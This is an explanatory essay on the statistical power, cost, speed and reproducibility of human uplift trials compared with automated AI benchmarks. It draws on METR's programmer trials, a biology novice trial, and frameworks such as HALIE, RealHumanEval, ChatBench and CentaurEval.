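S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1

In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. By chance, however, those tasks were also slightly harder according to the programmers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the remaining noise. The estimated effect is e^β − 1, which came to 19% more time with AI. The forecasts also made the estimate more precise, because they explained part of why some tasks took longer than others. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%, in a post about a later experiment that paid $50 an hour and produced a signal METR considers unreliable.

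The programmers, however, forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one participant, Philipp Burckhardt, later wrote that AI might have helped him less than he had expected or even hampered him. A survey would have estimated the effect much more cheaply, but in this case it would have got the direction wrong.

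The paper doesn't state the total pay, but it can be estimated from the hours worked. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, which they say was 29% of the total, so the work took about 493 hours. Multiplying 246 tasks by 2.0 hours gives almost the same figure. At $150 an hour, the work cost about $74,000. Training calls, interviews and other overhead took under five hours per person, which adds at most $12,000. Staff time is extra, including the time spent labelling the recordings.

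The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale of the equation, so the trial had 80% power to detect a slowdown of about 25% or a time saving of about 20%. That was enough to test the predictions, and the interval excludes all of them for these programmers and tasks. But the trial couldn't distinguish a slowdown of 5% from one of 35%. Detecting a 5% slowdown with tasks this variable would take about 5,000 tasks and $1.5 million in pay.

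Sixteen people are also too few to show which programmers AI helps. The only participant thought to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor appeared to work roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. When he was included, the estimated speedup for the experienced group fell to roughly zero.

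The main interval treats the tasks, rather than the programmers, as the sample. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that also allowed for the choice of programmers. Its lower end was already only 2%, so the evidence of a slowdown among similar programmers in general is weaker than the evidence for these 16. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising to unfamiliar code, smaller projects or later AI systems.

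Even a trial with about a hundred participants can give an imprecise estimate. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, but described their confidence interval as large. A very small trial can detect an effect if the effect is big enough. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a statistically significant benefit with five people who tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, though the sample was too small to show whether the benefit differed between fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who report uplift studies to state which effects the study had the power to detect.

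### Graders who disagree

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, at random. If the true success rates are 47.5% and 52.5%, the grader will record 48% and 52% on average. The 5-point difference shrinks to 4, and the trial needs about 2,450 people per group instead of 1,570.

Real disagreement can be greater. On GDPval, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. If every verdict were a choice between two options and the experts erred independently, that rate would mean each was wrong about 18% of the time, and the sample would have to be 2.4 times as large. The real figure may differ, because GDPval allowed ties and some disagreements may reflect different priorities rather than errors. Using several graders per answer reduces the noise but increases the cost.

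The way researchers put the question to graders also affects the price. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, asked 20 people to judge the same eight texts, two from each of four models. Five people used each of four methods. From their results, the researchers estimated how many graders a full comparison of the four models would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour:

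| Grading method | Minutes per person | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each text directly | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Say whether each text meets a criterion | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Choose between every pair of texts | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

The most expensive method costs almost 22 times as much as the cheapest, mostly because it requires more people. The time each person takes accounts for only a small part of the gap. These estimates are rough because they are based on five graders per method.

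The four methods also produced different rankings. GPT-4 always came first, but Luminous Base, a much smaller model, came second when graders compared pairs of texts and third when they rated texts directly. A laboratory that chose the cheapest method might therefore rank its middling models differently than it would with a more expensive one.

### Running an agent benchmark

Automated scoring eliminates the cost of paying graders, but running the agents also costs money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models across nine benchmarks, or just under $2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks from that leaderboard at roughly $800.

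Costs vary widely with the model and the length of the tasks. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, where agents take more steps per task, cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model in *EarlyEval*.

Short tasks can be very cheap to run. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction finance, has 40 tasks that each agent attempts five times. *CFAgentBench* estimates that all 200 attempts would cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. But a test with so few tasks can detect only large differences. With the variances in Miller's examples, a test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 to 19 points.

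Small improvements take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than its worst. With the median amount of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. At $500 a run, comparing two agents would cost $9,000 for a 2-point improvement and $36,000 for a 1-point improvement. The larger sum is nearly enough to pay 3,140 people on Prolific for an hour each.

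Those runs would show only which agent is better on these 500 tasks. To claim that it is better at software repair in general, evaluators also have to account for the choice of tasks. Based on Miller's figures for how much models' relative scores vary between tasks, 500 tasks are too few to reliably detect a general difference smaller than about 4 points, however often the agents repeat them. A laboratory choosing between two checkpoints may accept the narrower result, since it can test both on the same tasks again, but a customer choosing an agent for other work needs to know which is better in general.

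Published comparisons often have too little data to show whether two systems differ in accuracy. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven benchmarks and listed the agents for which no rival was both cheaper and more accurate. On such a list, each agent costs more and scores higher than the one before it. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

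### Paying once and paying every time

The cost of running a benchmark doesn't include the cost of building it. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up an existing benchmark could take one person a week. Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a large set of runs on an airline customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results when they found that the agent software had leaked test data to the models.

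Human reference work can cost far more than the computing. Professionals spent an average of seven hours on each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, or 9,240 hours in total. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $460,000, not including the cost of writing instructions or checking the tasks. OpenAI pays for this work once, however many models it tests, but it has to pay for expert grading for every model. At the same rate, the 1,980 hour-long comparisons would cost about $99,000 each time, which helps explain why OpenAI tried to automate the grading.

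A trial with participants has fixed costs too, such as designing the study and writing instructions, but most of the pay recurs with every comparison. METR couldn't rerun its 246 tasks with a newer assistant, because the programmers had already done them. Suppose a benchmark costs $460,000 to build and $1,000 for each comparison, while a trial costs $74,000 each time. The benchmark becomes cheaper overall at the seventh comparison, which a laboratory that tests ten changes a day would reach on the first day.

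## Why studies with people are slow and hard to repeat

Even a laboratory that can easily afford a trial has to wait for the result, and may have replaced the model by then. Testing the new model takes another group of people, who may be more skilled than the first or more used to working with AI.

### From protocol to publication

Researchers begin a study with participants by writing a protocol that sets out the task, the comparison, the outcome and the analysis. They often register it publicly, so they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks the risks and how participants give consent. The researchers then try the task on a few people in a pilot, recruit the rest, collect and analyse the data, and publish.

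Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) went through all of these stages for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who could attend four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks. The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. According to METR's (2026) post on five lessons from running the trial, the work took a team of four more than a year.

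*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with only ten people and a task of about three days, but notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. The paper is dated December 2025, a year after the release of the model it tested, OpenAI's o1.

Engineers running an existing benchmark skip most of these stages and can often get a score the same day. This speed matters because, according to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

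Models also lose their lead quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports figures from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about five times in the eight months between the first session of the biology trial and the date of its paper. A company deciding whether to release a model this month can't wait that long for results. Older results are still useful, though, because a new leader may be only slightly better and many people keep using older models.

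### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial because benchmark scores had started to look alarming. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who assessed them didn't know who had used AI. The participants knew which group they were in, as they do in nearly any study of a chatbot, and their expectations may have affected how they worked.

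The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI greatly lowering the completion rate, greatly raising it or having no effect.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, which required about 75 people per group for 90% power. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Expert advice and pilot tests had made the work look easier than it was.

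After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. Under the model's assumptions, the true factor has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This is weaker evidence than a result from an analysis registered in advance, because researchers who choose an analysis late have more freedom to find a pattern. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. The results suggest a modest benefit but don't establish one.

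The models changed while the trial was running. METR counts four frontier model launches during this period. Participants with AI got GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Paskov and colleagues point out that if everyone in the AI group receives an update at the same time, the comparison with the other group can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version instead. This gives a clearer result, but the model may be out of date when the paper appears, and researchers can't always keep using the same version. A cybersecurity specialist told Paskov and colleagues that while his team was planning a study, a model began refusing more requests and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

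### Which findings expire with the model

The success rates in the biology trial come from mid-2025 models and people with a few hours' training in using them. Some of the participants' difficulties may already have been resolved. For example, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues name a newer specialised system that makes fewer such errors. In the Los Alamos pilot, one finding was out of date before the main study began. A model used in an early version of the set-up kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, but the problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1.

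The result for people working without AI doesn't depend on any model. METR considers this result one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do with the internet alone. A later trial still needs its own comparison group, since its participants and search engines will differ. But its designers can choose a task and sample size with a much better idea of how many people will succeed.

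Findings about how people ask for help may also last longer than the success rates. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model spot what had gone wrong. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful on the one task for which the researchers tested this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A more accurate model would give them fewer wrong answers, but they might still miss the rest.

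Even these habits can change as people gain experience. A specialist at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from AI today but succeed with it after six months of learning. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users work with AI now with how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. An eight-week trial mostly measures present skill, while a decision to release a model also depends on what people will later learn to do with it.

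METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trials would show how much practical help a model with a given benchmark score provides, so the plan works only if that relationship stays fairly stable for six months. The company must also be able to reverse its decisions. If a trial reveals a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once it has released the files for anyone to download.

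The post names a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, as the main barrier to more trials. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Engineers can rerun those benchmarks on every new model, but METR notes that much of their value came from showing that models did worse than experts. Once models beat the experts, which often happens within months, rerunning the benchmarks no longer provides that reassurance.

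### Programmers who won't work without AI

A new trial also needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to its trial with experienced programmers. Ten of the original 16 took part, along with 47 new recruits, and they supplied more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

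METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, and the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are too low.

The reason is that the programmers had become selective. More of them declined to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

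An invented example shows how such choices affect the result. Suppose a group of programmers has 200 tasks. On 160 ordinary ones, AI cuts the time per task from 2 hours to 1.8. On the other 40, which suit AI especially well, it cuts the time per task from 5 hours to 1.

1. If the programmers submit and finish everything, the average task takes 2.6 hours without AI and 1.64 hours with it. The measured saving is 37%, which is correct.
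2. If they hold back 20 of the tasks that suit AI, the averages become 2.33 and 1.71 hours, and the measured saving falls to 27%.
3. Random assignment then gives each condition 80 ordinary tasks and 10 that suit AI. If the programmers abandon those 10 whenever they have to work without AI, the average without AI falls to 2 hours. The average with AI stays at 1.71, and the measured saving is only 14%.
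4. If the programmers who gain most from AI refuse to take part at all, their savings never enter the data.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for the tasks that programmers submit, but the results don't cover the tasks they hold back. If programmers abandon tasks after assignment, the comparison itself becomes less fair because the two conditions no longer contain similar work. Some of METR's programmers did this, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

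The example assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up. In METR's first trial, they expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down. If their expectations are only weakly related to the real savings, withholding tasks shrinks the sample without biasing the estimate much. METR's view that the true saving is larger than the estimate is therefore plausible, but how much larger is unknown.

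Agents have also made it harder to record how long a task takes. A programmer may spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions and then work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs. The task takes 50 minutes from start to finish but only 10 minutes of the programmer's attention. If three agents run at once, adding up their start-to-finish times counts some minutes three times.

METR is considering six other ways to study productivity, and each of them avoids only some of these problems:

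| Approach | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | People refusing to take part or to follow the assigned condition | Little evidence about long projects |
| Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers | Programmers holding back tasks that suit AI | The tasks may differ from their usual work |
| One condition per programmer for all tasks | Holding back or abandoning individual tasks | More people may refuse to take part; lower statistical power |
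| Observing ordinary work through public code and transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomly chosen group for comparison |
| Questionnaires combined with records of how people spend time | Nobody has to give up AI; several agents can run at once | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| Testing agents alone | No programmers to recruit | No measurement of uplift |

Companies could also use staggered product launches to run studies. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a company often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If the order in which users get the tool is unrelated to who they are, researchers can compare those who already have it with those still waiting. The study doesn't deprive anyone of the tool, because the company would have staggered the launch anyway. But the people waiting will often have an older AI tool, so the comparison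 shows the benefit of the new tool over the old one.

### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Patients in a drug trial, by contrast, usually can't get the experimental drug elsewhere.

To keep the internet group from using AI, Hong and colleagues supplied the computers, blocked AI services and the AI summaries in search results, and banned homework. At the end, four of the 76 people in the group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

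Researchers have much less control over what people do in online studies. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text. This was a small study of a task that language models do well, so the share may be lower elsewhere. In later work, the same group roughly halved language model use by asking workers to avoid it and by measures such as disabling copy and paste.

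If a share c of the comparison group uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else, a study measures

(1 − c) × U

instead of the full uplift U. With c at 40%, a real uplift of 20 percentage points appears as 12, and the study needs about 2.8 times as many participants to detect it.

Researchers could drop the group without AI and compare each new assistant with the tools people already use, which is often the better comparison for someone choosing a product. But one interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the point of comparison hide a large overall change. If five successive assistants each raise people's scores by 4 points over the one before, each study will find a gain of only 4 points, even though people may be scoring 20 points higher than they would without AI.

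### Repeating a protocol and rerunning code

A model normally starts each benchmark run with no memory of the last one, but a repeated trial needs new participants. A specialist told Paskov and colleagues that journal reviewers sometimes ask why a study didn't test some other model, as if the study were easy to rerun.

Even the written protocol may not describe exactly what happened. On the second day of the biology trial, the team added an easier way to move on from the opening task because so few people had passed it. After the last session, but before learning who had used AI, the team lowered the threshold for success on another task. Both changes were reasonable and the paper reports them, but a team repeating the trial would have to decide which version of the protocol to follow.

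Evidence from other fields suggests that repeated studies often disagree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which about half of published claims showed the same pattern in new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results. Reanalyses use no new participants, so differences between people can't explain those mismatches, and publishing the data and code should help. The paper also recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. This would prevent many false findings, but at 80% power it requires about 70% more participants, which makes trials even slower.

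The ReproHum project has examined this problem in language processing, where people often judge texts written by a program. Its page at CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre, describes a plan to have several laboratories repeat the same evaluations. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 13% of the papers examined had few enough obstacles and enough available information to be candidates for repetition. In *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023), Reiter writes that most authors could not or would not supply details of their experiments, and that every experiment the project looked at closely had mistakes in how it was carried out.

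*ReproHum #0927-03*, by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, failed to reproduce an earlier comparison of how fluent different systems' texts were. Its participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one system's text over another's. The team had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants or their individual answers, so it is hard to tell whether the people or the procedure caused the different result. Most of these studies used human graders reading short texts, whereas participants who spend weeks on a task have many more opportunities to do things differently.

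Better records would solve part of this problem, but different laboratories would still test different people. Search engine researchers tried to correct for that in the 1990s, in the interactive track of NIST's Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC). *Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites* (Lagergren and Over, 1998) describes an experiment in which nine research groups tested 12 search systems. All the groups used the same six topics and newspaper archive, but each recruited its own searchers, so a high score could come from either a good system or good searchers.

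To separate the effect of a search system from the skill of the people using it, each group also tested a shared system. If a group's searchers scored 50 with its own system and 45 with the shared one, the difference of 5 could be compared with the differences at other sites. This method works if searchers' skill raises their scores equally on both systems. The choice of topic affected the results most. An overall test indicated that the systems differed, but no pairwise difference was statistically significant. The next year, the organisers designed the experiment to support comparisons only within each group.

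### Repeatable scores that mislead

Automated tests avoid the problem of differing participants, but their results also depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains during a long session.

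Both scores are correct, and the 37-point gap comes from the harness, the software around the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models from different companies because every model gets the same harness. The higher score measures what the model can do with tools its maker designed for it, which may matter more to a customer who will have those tools. A laboratory that repeated the test without knowing which harness was used could get a very different result, and so could a second trial if the original paper didn't explain how much help participants received.

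A score can also be the same on every run because the test repeats the same error. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that many companies had used to compare coding models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the audit covered 138 issues that models often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), the stored tests could reject a correct repair. A model that repaired all 500 issues correctly could score as low as 84%, and running it ten more times wouldn't reveal the fault. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the issues during training, which could raise their scores without making them better at repairing software.

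OpenAI chose these issues because models struggled with them, so faulty tests are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark. The faults still matter for the best models, because once a model solves most of the easy issues, its remaining failures are increasingly likely to be caused by errors in the tests. Two laboratories could get the same score for such a model and both underestimate its ability.

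An AI laboratory can retest a model on the virology questions that prompted the biology trial and get a similar score. That score may accurately measure the model's answers, but it doesn't measure whether a beginner can use them at a laboratory bench. The biology trial tested that directly, but with so few successes that a repeat could easily give a different result.

Faults in automated tests are usually easy to correct. If a laboratory has kept a model's repairs, engineers can fix the stored tests and score the same repairs again without rerunning the model. Researchers can sometimes reanalyze a trial in a similar way, if they recorded enough. Hong and colleagues could examine partial progress because they had tracked participants through each step. If they had recorded only who finished, they would have needed a new group of novices and another eight weeks in the laboratory.

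## Evaluation frameworks that use real people

Researchers must recruit participants for each new study, but they can reuse the website, tasks, scoring rules and logging software from an earlier one. Since 2022, several groups have published these parts so that other teams can spend more of their time and money on recruitment. Some of the groups also tested models with known benchmark scores, so readers can check whether people do better with a model that scores higher when tested alone.

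### HALIE

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for studying people as they use a language model. The software records the contents of the screen, such as a question and the messages so far, and every action the user takes, such as typing or pressing a button. Other researchers can use this record, called a trace, to replay the session.

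Researchers can record a user's interaction with a model to study the process as well as the final output, for example by counting how many messages the user needed to answer a question. With a questionnaire, they can also ask for the user's own view and measure preferences such as enjoyment.

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces with four models. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci), and the fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs. Participants held conversations, answered multiple-choice questions, solved crosswords, summarised texts or wrote metaphors. For the multiple-choice task, 342 people from Mechanical Turk each answered ten questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, five with a model's help.

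People got 69% of the assisted questions right with TextDavinci and between 48% and 54% with the other models. In some subjects, however, the models' own scores poorly predicted how well people did with them. TextBabbage had the lowest score on nutrition alone, but its users tied for the highest. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues describe such reversals as a minority of their results. Each subject had only six questions, so the study shows that reversals can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do.

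In the crossword task, 350 people worked on a puzzle for about half an hour and could message a model for help. They rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did significantly worse on another. Fluent but wrong answers may explain this. For example, when someone asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage named the United States.

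Users also adapted to the models. Over the ten multiple-choice questions, they phrased fewer of their messages as questions and included the answer options more often. One person found that Davinci worked better if they typed the start of a sentence for it to finish. A benchmark that gives every model the same fixed prompt can't measure how much people gain by learning to use a particular model.

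### RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reusable evaluation for programming assistants. Participants write code in a browser with either a chat window or autocomplete suggestions. The software runs stored tests on the finished code, saves the work every 15 seconds, and logs which suggestions participants accept and how often they copy code from the chat. The model doesn't receive the task description unless the participant types it in.

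The study had 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, and each received a $15 gift card. They had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible from a pool of 17. One group of 39 people worked without AI, and seven groups of about 30 people each used a different assistant. The assistants were chat and autocomplete versions of CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, and a chat version of GPT-4o.

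Programmers generally worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but the gains weren't proportional. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, CodeLlama-34b's chat version scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b's, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o's users showed no significant further gain. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, after a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit.

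The groups were small, so the evidence for such a plateau is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.8% gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and the interval for the 8.3% gain runs from an 11.2% slowdown to a 24.6% speedup. The second gain could therefore be as large as the first. The GPT-4o group also took part later than the other groups, after that model's release, so random assignment didn't make them comparable.

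The comparison with people working without AI, who averaged 400 seconds per task, was also imprecise. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds per task when the researchers pooled results from its chat and autocomplete versions, while CodeLlama-7b added 10 seconds. No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap between benchmark scores and speed. AI appeared to cut the time for data-manipulation tasks by 26.3% and for changes to existing code by 17.1%, but to add 11.4% to the time for algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the assistants seemed least useful on the kind of task in that benchmark.

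How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions was a poor guide to how fast they worked with it. They accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 15% from GPT-3.5, although people using CodeLlama-34b worked faster than those using CodeLlama-7b. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still in place 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 lasted longer than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matched the speed results better than acceptance rates did. A product can record how long accepted code lasts almost as easily as it records acceptance, but three models are too few to establish that this measure predicts productivity.

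### ChatBench

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared people, models, and people using models on the same 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. For the main study, they recruited 650 people on Prolific. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. About half tried each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, and the others could use it straight away. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer, for a total of at most about $4,000 across the study.

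The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies. The researchers also collected 50 answers from each model to every question, using each of three methods. Two methods required the model to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do. The third let the model answer freely and used GPT-4o to extract its choice.

The letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores differed by 10. The researchers therefore closed about half of the gap by making the automated test more like a normal chat, which required no participants.

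The remaining difference affected the comparison between models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered freely and alone, by 9 points among people who could use the chatbot straight away, and by 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves. People still got better results with GPT-4o, but its lead was only a fifth to about a third as large as when the models answered alone.

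Chang and colleagues found two reasons for this. People sometimes left out details that the benchmark always supplies, which made it harder for the model to answer. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did not do worse than Llama alone.

The model-alone scores were also poor predictors of which questions people would get right with AI. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by sampling noise, it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Combining the model's score with the score of people working alone raised the correlation to at most 0.63, which explains about 40% of the variation. A laboratory therefore can't reliably predict how people will do with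 a model by testing the people and the model separately.

Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated user on some of the conversations and tested it against others. The simulated user starts with a benchmark question, as each participant did, and plays a person trying to answer it. On questions left out of the training data, this training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26. To use the simulated user on a new assistant, a laboratory would also need evidence that it predicts results for models whose users weren't in the training data.

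ChatBench probably understates some of the difficulties of ordinary use. Its participants saw a complete question with four possible answers, whereas someone with a medical or legal problem may not know which facts matter. But a person with a real problem has more reason to check the answer than a participant who stands to earn 10 cents.

### CentaurEval

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims to find programming tasks that people and models can solve only by working together. Its 45 task templates have features that make the tasks hard for models, such as unclear requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They also include repetitive work that takes a person a long time. Software turns each template into different versions by changing details such as the company, the amount of data and the names in the code.

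In the study, 45 computer science students and recent graduates each attempted four tasks, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot. They worked in a standard code editor that opened in the browser. The system recorded their time, their use of the model and whether their code passed hidden tests. Luo and colleagues also ran models without human help on 450 fixed versions of the tasks. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in the comparison:

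| Condition | Attempts that passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Model alone, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Participants succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot. The confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap, but they don't account for the same people working in both. A test that used the paired results found a significant difference. On the hardest third of the tasks, successes rose from 2 to 7 out of 30.

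The model scored low largely because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions and each of the other leading models solved at most 10%. The results therefore show that collaboration helped on tasks selected to be hard for models, but not how common such tasks are in real programming work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection will go out of date as models solve more of the tasks alone.

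CentaurEval partly solves a problem in METR's trial, where programmers couldn't repeat tasks they had already completed. A new version of a template has different details, but someone who remembers the underlying solution would still have an advantage. The method also takes a lot of time. The 180 attempts took about 150 hours if every failed attempt counts as a full hour, as it did in the analysis. Repeating the study with professionals would cost about $22,500 in pay at the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced programmers.

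*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied people helping an AI agent. The agent attempts a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, an expert grades the work against a list of requirements, and the agent uses the expert's comments to try again. After one round of comments, agents completed 18% to 23% of the jobs they had first failed. They might have completed some of these on a second attempt without the comments. The study also doesn't measure uplift, because the expert doesn't use the agent to do a job.

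### Experiments inside products

Researchers who offer people a useful tool can collect data while they do their own work. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a coding assistant that lets programmers choose between code completions from different models. The researchers collected more than 11,600 votes across ten models, and the resulting ranking differed from those from fixed benchmarks and chat-based comparisons. They attribute this partly to the different kinds of work people brought to the assistant.

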